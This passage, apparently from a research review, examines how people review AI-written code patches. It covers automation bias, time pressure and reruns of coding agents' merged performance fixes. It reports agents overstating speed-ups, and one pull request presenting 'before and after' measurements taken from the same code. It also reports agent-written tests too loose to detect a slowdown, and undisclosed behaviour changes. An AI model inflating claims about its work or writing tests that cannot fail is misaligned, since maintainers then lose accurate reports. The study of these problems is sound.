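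One of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found by hand was for scikit-learn. Its OPTICS clustering method has a setting, `min_samples`, that can be a whole number or a fraction of the data. The method crashed when a user supplied a fraction. An agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests but did not change every place in the code that used the setting, so the method still raised an error for some fractions. The changed lines look reasonable on their own. Someone who has worked on the method is much more likely than a newcomer to know where else the code uses the setting.

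This fits Monperrus's objection to the 2013 patch rankings, whose raters were new to the programs. The 2014 and 2024 experiments tested only general programming experience, not knowledge of the code being repaired.

Still, METR's study does not show how much this knowledge helps, because no outsiders reviewed the same patches for comparison. The maintainers were also strict, rejecting about a third of the human patches, and a stricter reviewer will stop more wrong patches even without understanding the code better. They also only had to judge patches, while most people in the repair experiments had to produce a fix.

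A fairer test would give the same passing patches, each already known to be correct or wrong, to maintainers and to equally experienced developers from other projects. If the maintainers accepted fewer wrong patches than the other developers but just as many correct ones, the likely reason would be their knowledge of the code. It would also help to know how long each review took, which METR asked the maintainers to record along with their confidence in each decision. METR reports no results for either, so we can't tell from the study whether more careful reviews caught more faults.

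## Automation bias, review time and deadlines

The time a reviewer spends on a machine-written patch is some evidence of whether they check it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials at Meta that measured this time. The tool studied writes a patch to carry out a reviewer's comment on a code change, and the change's author can apply the patch with a click. For example, one reviewer asked an author to set a value if a dictionary did not already contain it, and the tool supplied the code.

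These patches answered a colleague's request rather than repairing a reported bug. But they had usually passed similar checks, because the tool showed a patch only if it compiled and passed the tests and code-style checks, or if a reviewer approved it.

### Meta's two trials

The first trial ran for five weeks in October and November 2024. It compared reviews in which GPT-4o wrote patches with reviews that had none. Both reviewers and authors saw the patches. In the second trial, which began the day after the first ended, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them.

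| Change compared with no patches | Reviewers saw the patches | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% (p = .029) | +0.42% (p = .86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking | +6.7% (p < .001) | +1.24% (p = .66) |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = .095) | +0.26% (p = .67) |

The paper gives two different figures for how much longer reviewers spent looking in the first trial. Its table gives 6.7%, which is shown here, while its text gives 5.5% with p = .029, the same figures as for time in review.

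Maddila and colleagues attribute the increase to a sense of responsibility. Reviews took longer when more patches appeared, even if reviewers only viewed them. Engineers said they felt they had to vet every patch before approving the change.

Collapsing the patches seems to have solved the problem, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The second trial's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for time in review of about 4% shorter to 5% longer, so an increase almost as large as the first trial's is still possible. The difference between the two trials is not statistically significant (p is about 0.14).

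Meta treated the extra time as a drawback. It is also mildly encouraging, since people who approve a machine's patches on trust would not spend longer on them. But neither trial measured whether reviewers caught any errors. Code authors applied a patch for 10.7% of suitable comments when reviewers could see the patches and 10.5% when the patches were collapsed, so the reviewers' reading had little effect on how many patches were applied, though it may have affected which ones.

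A colleague still has to approve the change, including any patch the author applies, so collapsing patches mainly saves reviewers from reading the roughly four in five that authors never use.

Google found no slowdown in a similar trial of automated review comments, described in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024). In July 2023 the company turned the comments on for about half of its developers, chosen at random. Neither the length of reviews nor the time developers actively spent on them changed significantly. A comment about coding practices probably takes less effort to check than a patch.

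### Filtering patches before review

A company can also save reviewers' time by discarding bad patches before review. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate Meta agent that writes fixes for failing tests. Once a fix passes the tests and an automatic analysis of the code, a language model judges whether it is good enough to send to an engineer. The researchers tuned this model on fixes that engineers had labelled appropriate or inappropriate, to remove those that pass the test in an inappropriate way, which would include many overfitting patches.

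The judge's precision on low-quality fixes was 0.867, meaning engineers agreed with about 87% of its rejections and considered the other 13% acceptable. Precision doesn't measure the share of bad fixes the judge catches. Over three months of ordinary use, engineers reviewed 80% of the agent's fixes and merged 31.5% of those, or about a quarter of the total.

Engineers at Meta did not approve whatever the agent sent them. More than two-thirds of the fixes they reviewed went unmerged, even though these fixes had already passed several filters. Not all of the unmerged fixes were wrong, and some served as a starting point for an engineer's own solution.

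### Looking longer without looking more closely

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested whether people read code differently if they believe a machine wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants, so differences in the code itself could not explain the results.

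Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a passage of 25 lines. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Shorter jumps would have suggested more detailed reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants read for longer but no more thoroughly. Several had said in interviews that they were more careful with AI code.

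The label may have attracted attention for reasons unrelated to AI. It came with a coloured highlight and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, while the comparison passages had neither. A label naming a human author, with the same highlight, would have been a better comparison. The researchers also put faults into the files but did not count how many of the faults people found, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped.

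The files came without tests, which may matter a great deal for plausible patches. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. A reviewer who did this with the leap-year patch would look at three passing tests instead of the line with the mistake.

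### What generated reviews do to attention

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong output, but it can also make them overlook a problem because the tool did not point it out. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied a setting where this could happen. Twenty-nine developers, all with professional experience, wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition they started from nothing, in another they started from a review by GPT-4, and in the third they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review but told participants that a machine had generated it.

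| Starting point | Issues reported (mean) | Planted issues found (median) | Different lines commented on | Minutes (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 484 | 42 |
| GPT-4 review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 | 56 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 407 | 57 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues than developers who worked alone, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted issues, and the differences in time were not significant.

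GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%. The issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, which could explain part of the shortfall. But the developers' comments clustered around the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned, which suggests that they searched the rest of the program less.

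One of the planted bugs made a hexadecimal conversion program use base 8 instead of base 16. GPT-4's review did not mention it, and a reviewer who concentrated on the places GPT-4 had commented on could easily have missed it too.

The study is small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval implied by their regression runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. The planted issues were also less serious than the paper's phrase "high-severity" suggests. Only about 14 of the 48 were functional defects, and the others were problems such as duplicated code and misleading documentation. Two outside developers gave the planted issues an average severity of 2.2 out of 3, compared with 1.6 for the extra issues GPT-4 raised.

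Developers kept 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. This is not necessarily bias, because many of them were valid. Developers given the complete review also took as long as the others, which suggests that they checked its comments before keeping them.

### Questioning a partner, trusting an assistant

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared developers working in pairs with developers working alone using GitHub Copilot. The participants were 19 students with programming experience, according to Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025). Six pairs worked without AI, and seven people used Copilot. The Copilot users tended to accept its suggestions with less scrutiny than the paired developers gave each other's suggestions. Sven Apel, who led the research, attributes this to complacency, an assumption that the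 AI's output is probably good enough.

The comparison can't isolate that cause. Two people who share a task have to talk about it, so their doubts are easy to observe, while someone working alone may check a suggestion silently. Copilot's suggestions may also have been simpler than a partner's. The reported findings cover how people treated suggestions, not how many of the accepted ones were wrong.

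In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals for an hour each as they worked on their own or open-source projects. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions and labelled each one with any cognitive biases they thought it showed. They found at least one bias in 456 of the 808 actions that involved a language model (56.4%). By subtraction, the share for the other actions was about 44%. By the paper's counts, 46% of all biased actions involved a model, although the abstract gives this figure as 56.4%.

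Automation bias belongs to a category that Zhou and colleagues call "suggester preference", which accounted for 102 of the 808 actions (12.6%). One professional building a web page did not want to deal with HTML, so he pasted in ChatGPT's code without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant. After seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors, which was the only test he applied.

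These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of what someone was thinking. Participants later reversed 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model, about the same as the rate for all actions involving one (29.5%). They reversed only about 22% of the suggester-preference actions, either because these were often reasonable decisions or because people did not notice the mistakes. We can't tell which from the study, and the same uncertainty would apply to a wrong patch that nobody has reverted.

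### A countdown in the pathology laboratory

The clearest experiment on AI advice and time pressure comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 trained pathology staff estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first worked alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI model's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

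The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a genetic test. They counted automation bias when a participant's correct estimate became wrong after they saw a wrong one from the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, participants corrected a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's. Overall, the AI made estimates more accurate.

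The rate of automation bias was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each. With so few cases, the study could have missed a rise of about four percentage points. People did move further towards the AI's estimates when they were in a hurry, and in the cases of automation bias their average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. The researchers did not test that increase in error for significance.

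The 7% is not comparable to a false acceptance rate, because its denominator includes all the estimates for which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong alone. The rate among people who could have been misled must therefore be higher. But estimates of this kind vary a lot, and some people would have crossed the 25% line two weeks later without any advice. There was no second round without AI, so we don't know how many.

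*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same data, found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. The repair experiments found no protective effect of experience, but the two results may be compatible, because someone who discounts all advice is not necessarily better at spotting wrong advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also discuss a way to judge how much reliance is too much. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of advice is:

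(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is generally sensible if the advice is well intentioned and independent, and averaging works best when both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. On a closely related measure, participants averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, both close to 0.5. A habit of averaging can improve accuracy overall and still lead to some mistakes.

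A reviewer must either approve a wrong patch or not, so they can't average it with their own opinion. But we can still ask whether they rely on the tool as much as its accuracy justifies.

### Deadlines in software work

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on deadlines and similar pressures. Most of the better studies found that people under pressure worked faster and produced lower-quality work. The experiments closest to code review had more mixed results.

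| Task under time pressure | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in written requirements | fewer found, not significant (p = 0.342) | more defects per hour (p = 0.002) |
| Testing a program by hand | fewer defects found (p < 0.001) | more defects per hour (p < 0.001) |
| Writing simple database queries | fewer correct (p < 0.001) | no significant change (p = 0.51) |
| Writing complex database queries | fewer correct, not significant (p = 0.128) | no significant change (p = 0.82) |

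The first of these is most like review, because participants read a document and looked for faults in it. Its result does not show that deadlines are harmless, because a small experiment can miss a real loss. The manual-testing experiment also suggests a remedy, since several hurried testers would together have found 71% more defects than testers who took their time, for the same total effort. The gain depends on different people finding different defects, so using several reviewers may help less when a patch's fault is hard for everyone to see.

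In another experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people choosing software to buy put less effort into details when under time pressure. They also felt less confident and were more inclined to postpone the decision. In a survey of 226 people, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software review.

None of these experiments varied the deadline for people reviewing machine-written patches, so the claim that deadlines make people approve more wrong ones is an inference. It is plausible because hurried people look at fewer details and, in the pathology experiment, relied more on the AI. But Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automated advice. A hurried reviewer can also postpone a patch, which delays a good fix but does no harm if the patch is wrong. The effect may therefore depend on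 who faces the deadline, since someone who has to ship a fix tonight has a reason to approve it, while a volunteer with a long queue can ignore it.

### When checking less is reasonable

A reviewer who checks a reliable tool's patches less closely than a beginner's may be making a sensible choice. Suppose a share *q* of passing patches are wrong, a close check catches a wrong one with probability *d*, a merged error costs *L* hours to deal with later, and the check takes *k* hours. If we ignore the cost of rejecting good patches by mistake, the check saves time on average when:

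*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*

If a half-hour check catches half of the wrong patches and each merged error creates 10 hours of extra work, the check saves time on average when more than 10% of patches are wrong. If an error creates 100 hours of work, the threshold falls to 1%. Audits have found that between a tenth and a third of agents' passing patches are wrong, so with these hypothetical figures a close check would usually be worthwhile. If a tool were wrong 2% of the time, reviewers could reasonably look quickly at minor changes and carefully at anything dangerous.

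Automated reviewers could shift this balance by catching errors before a person looks. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. The best agent named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. For bugs that human reviewers originally missed, its rate was 64.2%. If 20% of patches were wrong, and such an agent caught 64% of those and they were fixed before human review, about 7% of the patches reaching a human reviewer would still be wrong, which is below the 10% threshold in the example.

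But the remaining errors would probably be harder for a person to find too, so *d* would fall and a check would be worth even less. We should therefore expect little from human review in such cases, but this doesn't show that the patches are safe. Yang and colleagues also found that agents did worse on large changes, on bugs that required knowledge of other parts of the code, and on a company's private projects. Reviewers who trusted the agent equally everywhere would trust it too much in those cases.

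People who weigh the time spent checking against the risk of an error should check more closely when a tool has a worse record or an error would do more damage. People with automation bias would adjust too little. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving reviewers the same wrong patches, telling them truthfully how often the tool is right, and varying that figure between groups. None of the software studies described here did this. In the 2024 repair experiment, a decision to save time is unlikely to be the main reason for the mistakes, because people with deceptive suggestions worked almost as long as people with no suggestions.

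Even a sensible calculation can lead to too many wrong approvals if the reviewer spends the time on the check and somebody else has to deal with the error. The reviewer's estimate of *q* may also be too low. People learn that a tool is unreliable by seeing its mistakes, but an overfitting patch has already passed the tests, and its fault may not appear for months. A reviewer who has approved 50 patches and heard no complaints may conclude that the tool is nearly always right, although several of those patches could be wrong.

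## Merged performance fixes that were run again

A performance fix is a change to a program's code meant to reduce the time, memory or other resources it uses. When a fix meant to make a program faster doesn't, people may never complain, because the program still gives the right answers at its old speed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran some of the performance fixes that projects had accepted from coding agents to check whether they worked as claimed. (This is a different group from the Qi and colleagues who re-examined GenProg's results in 2015.) An earlier study, *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025), had pointed out that there was little evidence that agents' changes bring measurable improvements.

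### Why a passing test cannot show a speed-up

Most tests compare a function's result with the expected one, so a slow function and a fast one both pass if they return that result. If somebody replaced the calculation in `is_leap` with a table of stored answers, the tests would give the same results before and after the change, whichever version was faster.

A test can also time the code, but someone has to choose the limit. For the build tool rsbuild, an agent added a test that requires a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the function could become more than 2,000 times slower and still pass.

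Timing the two versions once is not reliable either. Qi and colleagues cite an experiment in which irrelevant details, such as the order in which the build linked a program's parts, changed running times enough to turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. To check a performance claim, a maintainer has to run both versions repeatedly under the same conditions.

### From 71,677 pull requests to 30 reruns

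The fixes came from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The version used has 71,677 pull requests by six agents, up to October 2025, in repositories that more than 100 users had starred. The researchers narrowed these down in three steps:

1. A text filter searched titles and descriptions for signs of a performance fix, such as the phrase "takes too long". It kept 7,660 pull requests.
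2. Two language models judged whether the main change removed an inefficiency in the product itself, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 1,613.
3. Two researchers independently checked each of these, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories.

Most of the 351 removed in the last step were new features or reorganised code that only mentioned performance. An audit suggests that the text filter missed about a tenth of the real performance fixes.

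Projects had merged 625 of the 1,262 fixes and closed 480 without merging them, while 157 were still open. They had therefore accepted 57% of the fixes they had decided on. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 agent pull requests, reports a similar rate of 55% for performance changes. This was the lowest rate for any type of task, compared with 71% overall.

For the reruns, Qi and colleagues started from the 216 merged fixes that had changed at least one test file. They picked 30 that they could build and run without a network, a database, a graphics processor or a user interface. They built the program before and after each fix and ran the same operation on both versions at three sizes. The smallest was the size used in the pull request's own test, and the next was 10 to 100 times larger. The largest matched the pull request's claim or was as big as they could practically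 run. They ran each version 12 times at each size, alternating between the two.

A fix delivered if it met these conditions at the largest size:

- The median cost per operation, usually in time or memory, fell by at least 5%.
- The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).
- Cliff's delta was at least 0.147. This measure compares every run of the new version with every run of the old one, and subtracts the share of comparisons that the new version loses from the share it wins. A value of 0.147 means that it wins about 57% of them, if there are no ties.
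- If the pull request claimed a specific improvement, the 95% confidence interval of the measured improvement reached that number.

### How many merged fixes delivered

| Result at the largest size | Claimed a number | Claimed no number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 | – | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Of the nine fixes in the last row, six showed no gain of at least 5% and three made the program slower. The criterion was easier to meet for fixes with no specific claimed gain, since any reliable gain of 5% was enough. Of the ten fixes with a specific claimed gain, only four achieved it. But the median fix improved performance by a factor of 1.8, so many of these changes were well worth making.

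The result often depended on the size of the task. Eight fixes made the program slower at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that worked did so only at the larger sizes.

The tests that came with the fixes were little help in telling good fixes from bad ones. In 28 cases these tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed even without the fix. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance-related reason. In four cases, the fix's own tests failed on the merged code.

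Nine of the 30 fixes had a test that checked some aspect of performance. Three of those nine delivered, compared with 15 of the other 21. The difference is not significant (p = 0.10), and the groups are too small to show whether such tests help.

### Faster code that gives different results

A speed-up should normally leave a program's results unchanged, so the old code can serve as a reference. This makes wrong performance fixes easier to detect than wrong bug fixes, where the old code is known to be faulty. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines, used them for differential testing, and recorded every input on which the outputs differed.

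The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In 10 of these, the difference was intended or did not affect the rest of the program. For example, one parser now raised an error on input that had made the old version hang. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention.

Ten of the 14 unmentioned changes were faults, because the new version failed or returned a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle and the old version had handled. These ten resemble the leap-year patch, which failed for the year 2000. The other four did not meet this standard, so it is fairer to call them undisclosed changes.

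One of the 14 was in a library that controls who may do what in a program. Roles can inherit permissions from other roles, and after the fix, a failed condition in the inheriting role could hide a permission that the parent role granted. Another was in a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, it let a blocked client through. A small test would be unlikely to reach that number.

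A third of the 30 merged fixes in the sample broke something that had worked (95% confidence interval about 19% to 51%). As few as eight may have delivered their improvement without breaking anything. The sample excludes any faulty fixes that the projects rejected, so the one-third figure is not a false acceptance rate.

### Two merged fixes, from claim to measurement

Cal.com is a scheduling program with a function, `getSlots`, that finds free appointment times. The coding agent Devin reported in a pull request that this function took about six seconds with hundreds of date ranges. The old code compared each new slot with all the earlier ones. Devin replaced this with a sorted list and a search that stops at the first match, and reported that the function now took about 70 milliseconds, making it 85 times faster.

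Devin also added a test with up to 2,000 date ranges and a two-second limit. Three minutes after the pull request opened, a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the pull request, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. Nobody reported repeating the measurement.

This test is much better than the one for rsbuild, because the old code would fail it. But the function could become 25 times slower than Devin's reported figure and still finish within two seconds. The maintainers had good reason to expect some improvement, since replacing a repeated scan with a sorted lookup is a standard way to speed up code. The figure of 85 comes from the agent's own report, and Qi and colleagues do not report rerunning this fix.

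They did rerun a similar change to java-util, a library of Java tools. It changed how a compact map, a structure that stores values under keys, looks up a key. The old code checked the keys one by one. The new code used binary search, which checks the middle key, discards the half that can't contain the right one, and repeats. With 600 keys, binary search needs at most ten steps, while checking one by one needs about 300 on average.

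The measurements support this reasoning for large maps. With 600 keys the new version was 4.8 times faster, but with the four keys in the pull request's test it was 9% slower. Binary search also works only if the keys are in order, and the merged version could miss a key when a program had inserted keys in descending order. The project later fixed this bug. A reviewer who knew that binary search is faster on large maps could still have missed it.

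### What went with acceptance

Qi and colleagues found that merged and rejected fixes differed most clearly in how the repository had treated earlier pull requests from agents.

| Repository's history when the fix arrived | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| Had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests | 33% |
| Had merged between 40% and 91% | 57% |
| Had merged more than 91% | 84% |
| Had never received a pull request from this agent | 37% |
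| Had received some from this agent but merged none | 31% |
| Had merged 1–4 from this agent | 51% |
| Had merged 5–19 | 58% |
| Had merged 20 or more | 70% |

The odds of acceptance were 13.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 30.0) in a repository that had merged all of its earlier agent pull requests as in one that had merged none, in a regression that adjusts for the agent, the size of the change and other factors. A fix with a 30% chance of acceptance in the repository that had merged none would have about an 85% chance in the one that had merged all.

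Evidence about a fix made no detectable difference to whether projects accepted it. They accepted 55% of fixes that changed tests, 58% of those that didn't, and 51% of those with a performance test or benchmark. Rejected fixes included a measurement slightly more often than merged ones (20% versus 15%), but the difference was not significant after adjusting for which agent wrote the fix.

Merged and rejected fixes did differ in one feature of the code, the share of changed lines that were deletions, which averaged 0.26 in merged fixes and 0.15 in rejected ones. The difference held among fixes by the same agent and within the same repository. Maintainers seem to prefer a fix that replaces existing code to one that adds a new cache or helper beside it.

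### Habit or reasonable trust

It can be sensible to rely on a source's record. A maintainer who has merged 20 of an agent's patches has had a chance to learn what it does well, and may have found better ways to instruct it. Some maintainers also seem to have paid attention to the code. In repositories with a middling merge rate, fixes that deleted a larger share of lines were clearly more likely to succeed. In another test, a language model compared 40 pairs of fixes without seeing their outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. This is only modest evidence that the merged fixes were better when first submitted, because the model may have been trained on some of these public pull requests and some of the merged fixes had probably improved during review.

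Other details suggest that people merge more out of habit. For three of the agents (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), the person who runs the agent opens the pull request and usually merges it too. These people merged 306 of the fixes themselves, about half of all merged fixes. They merged 209 of the 306 within an hour, nearly always without a written comment. A high merge rate in such a repository may just reflect how one person works.

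The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, merged one such fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. The new code checks whether it already has the data for the current sound, but it never records which sound the data belongs to, so it repeats the calculation every time it draws decoded audio.

*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of 0.03 hours (less than two minutes) for agents' performance fixes and 2.65 hours for people's. Two minutes leaves little time to repeat measurements after the pull request is opened, though the person running the agent may have tested the change beforehand.

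In one project, crewAI, who proposed a fix seems to have mattered more than what it changed. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, according to its description, were duplicating some results. The pull request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The first proposal may have come at a bad time, but the same thing happened to two other agent fixes in the project.

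An agent's record of merged speed-ups is a reason to trust it only if someone checked whether the changes made the code faster, and reviewers seldom asked whether they did. Qi and colleagues don't report whether fixes worked more often in repositories with high merge rates, and 30 reruns would hardly be enough to tell.

### Rejected fixes whose claims held

The researchers also drew 30 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and managed to run 23 of them. They counted a claim as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half of the claimed one. If *r*<sub>c</sub> is the claimed speed-up and *r*<sub>m</sub> the measured one, the condition is:

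*r*<sub>m</sub> − 1 ≥ ½(*r*<sub>c</sub> − 1)

A fix with a claimed speed-up of 3 times had to achieve at least 2 times. If no figure was claimed, a speed-up of 1.2 times was enough.

Six of the 23 claims held, four held partly, and 13 did not hold. Six of those 13 fixes made the program slower. One, for an add-on to the 3D program Blender, made a benchmark 57 times slower. Its pull request included measurements supposedly taken before and after the change, but both came from the same version of the code. A rejected fix for Cal.com was 25% slower and returned only half of the available appointment times for one time zone.

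Projects also turned down some real improvements. One rejected fix cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27, and another stopped a web page from making 20,000 unnecessary calls in ten seconds as it loaded. However, two of the ten fixes whose claims held fully or partly also broke something. One sped up a tool for controlling web browsers, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

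A maintainer can also have a good reason to refuse a fix whose measurement is accurate. In the Thoth project, Copilot postponed some slow imports until the program received its first `INIT` command, and reported that loading one module now took 13 milliseconds instead of about 170. The maintainer replied that there is always an `INIT`, so every session would still wait for the imports.

No reason appears in the discussion for 61% of the 480 rejected fixes, so nobody can tell whether the maintainers doubted the claim. Someone asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected fixes. Devin automatically closed 37 of its own fixes after a week without activity, so some good fixes probably failed because nobody looked at them.

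### How far the reruns can be trusted

In the reruns, 18 of the 30 merged fixes delivered, and the claims held for 6 of the 23 rejected fixes. Qi and colleagues warn against concluding from this difference that maintainers can recognise good fixes, because the two sets of reruns followed different rules. A fix that claimed a threefold speed-up and reliably achieved a 2.2-fold one would count as reproduced in the rejected group but as falling short in the merged group. A fix with no claimed number and a reliable 1.1-fold speed-up would count as delivered in the merged group but only as partly reproduced in the rejected group.

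The rejected fixes also had a less thorough test, with three runs per version instead of 12. For 16 of the 23, the AI agent that did the reruns had to invent the task for comparing the two versions. It might have chosen a task that the fix was never meant to speed up, so some claims that failed could hold in ordinary use.

The 30 merged fixes were not a random sample. All of them changed a test, which only about a third of merged fixes did, and all were easy to run in isolation. Small, self-contained changes like these may be the least likely to produce a noticeable gain, so the researchers think the sample's failure rate could be higher than the rate for merged fixes in general. At least five of the 30 came from a single project, FrostWire. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the share with no significant gain would be about 17% to 48%.

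The count of ten faults depends on judgements about what each function was meant to handle, and a project's maintainers might dispute some of them. It could also be too low, since generated tests miss some faults. All the fixes date from October 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may test their own speed-ups more carefully.

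## Reverts and follow-up fixes after merging

Rerunning a merged change, as Qi and colleagues did with 30 performance fixes, takes much more work than checking what the project later did to the code. If somebody finds a fault, the project may revert (undo) the change or merge a follow-up fix. For the leap-year patch, a revert would bring back `year % 4 == 0`, and a follow-up fix would add the missing exception for years such as 2000.

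Researchers have counted reverts and follow-up fixes across tens of thousands of pull requests. Some counts suggest that agents' merged changes need repair more often than people's, while others show no difference or the opposite.

### Linking a fix to the change it repairs

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from AIDev, the same collection that the performance study used, in projects with at least 500 stars. They treated a later pull request as a candidate fix for an earlier one if it met four conditions:

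- The project merged it within 30 days of the earlier one.
- AIDev classified it as a fix.
- It changed at least one of the same files.
- At least one of those shared files was more than routine material, such as a changelog or a generated file.

Two people can edit the same file in the same month for unrelated reasons, so most candidate pairs were likely to be unrelated. Two researchers read 50 pairs of pull requests and judged whether the later one repaired a problem the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the other 4,716 pairs. One researcher checked a fresh sample of 100 pairs and confirmed 54 of the 60 fixes the model had reported. The model was right equally often about agents' merges and people's.

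Of the 4,505 agent merges that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

To compare agents with people, the researchers used a period that ended on 28 June 2025 for both.

| | Agents' merges | People's merges |
|---|---|---|
| Number followed | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

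Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's merge as for a person's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, the ratio of probabilities is almost the same, at 1.59. In the raw figures, agents' merges needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 than people's.

### What a higher fix rate can mean

The comparison adjusts only for the repository, not for the kind or size of the change, so the agents' higher rate may not mean that their code had more faults, though that is the simplest explanation. A new feature usually needs more repairs than a documentation change, whoever writes it. If people gave agents more of the work that tends to need repairs, the agents' rate would be higher even if their code were equally good.

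The agents seem to have worked in files that were getting more bug fixes anyway. By subtraction, about 17.2% of their merges had later fixes in the same files but none that repaired the merge itself, compared with 12.4% of people's merges.

People can fix only the faults they notice, so code that people use every day will get more fixes than equally faulty code that nobody runs. The agent that wrote the merged change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, and half of the fixes within 30 days arrived in the first week. Someone working with an agent may merge a first version and send a correction the next day, while a person writing by hand might make the same correction before merging. In that case, a higher fix rate partly reflects closer attention after the merge.

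Takerngsaksiri and colleagues may have undercounted fixes, especially for human merges, because they searched only the pull requests in their two collections, one by agents and one by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDev's human pull requests as a stratified sample, so the search would miss any fix that a person wrote outside that sample. People wrote 89.1% of the fixes found for human merges but only 27.4% of those found for agent merges, so missing fixes would lower the human rate more. If the sample contained only half of the fixes that people wrote, adding the rest would reduce the odds ratio from 1.62 to about 1.1. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because they applied the same linking rules to both groups, but those rules can't correct for fixes missing from the data.

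Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, collected all the commits merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They followed each added line until a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified that commit by its purpose. Overall, later commits changed agents' lines about as often as people's. But the rate of corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, was 46% higher for agents' lines. In the months after a project's share of agent code rose, its rate of corrective work tended to be higher, including the corrective work that people did.

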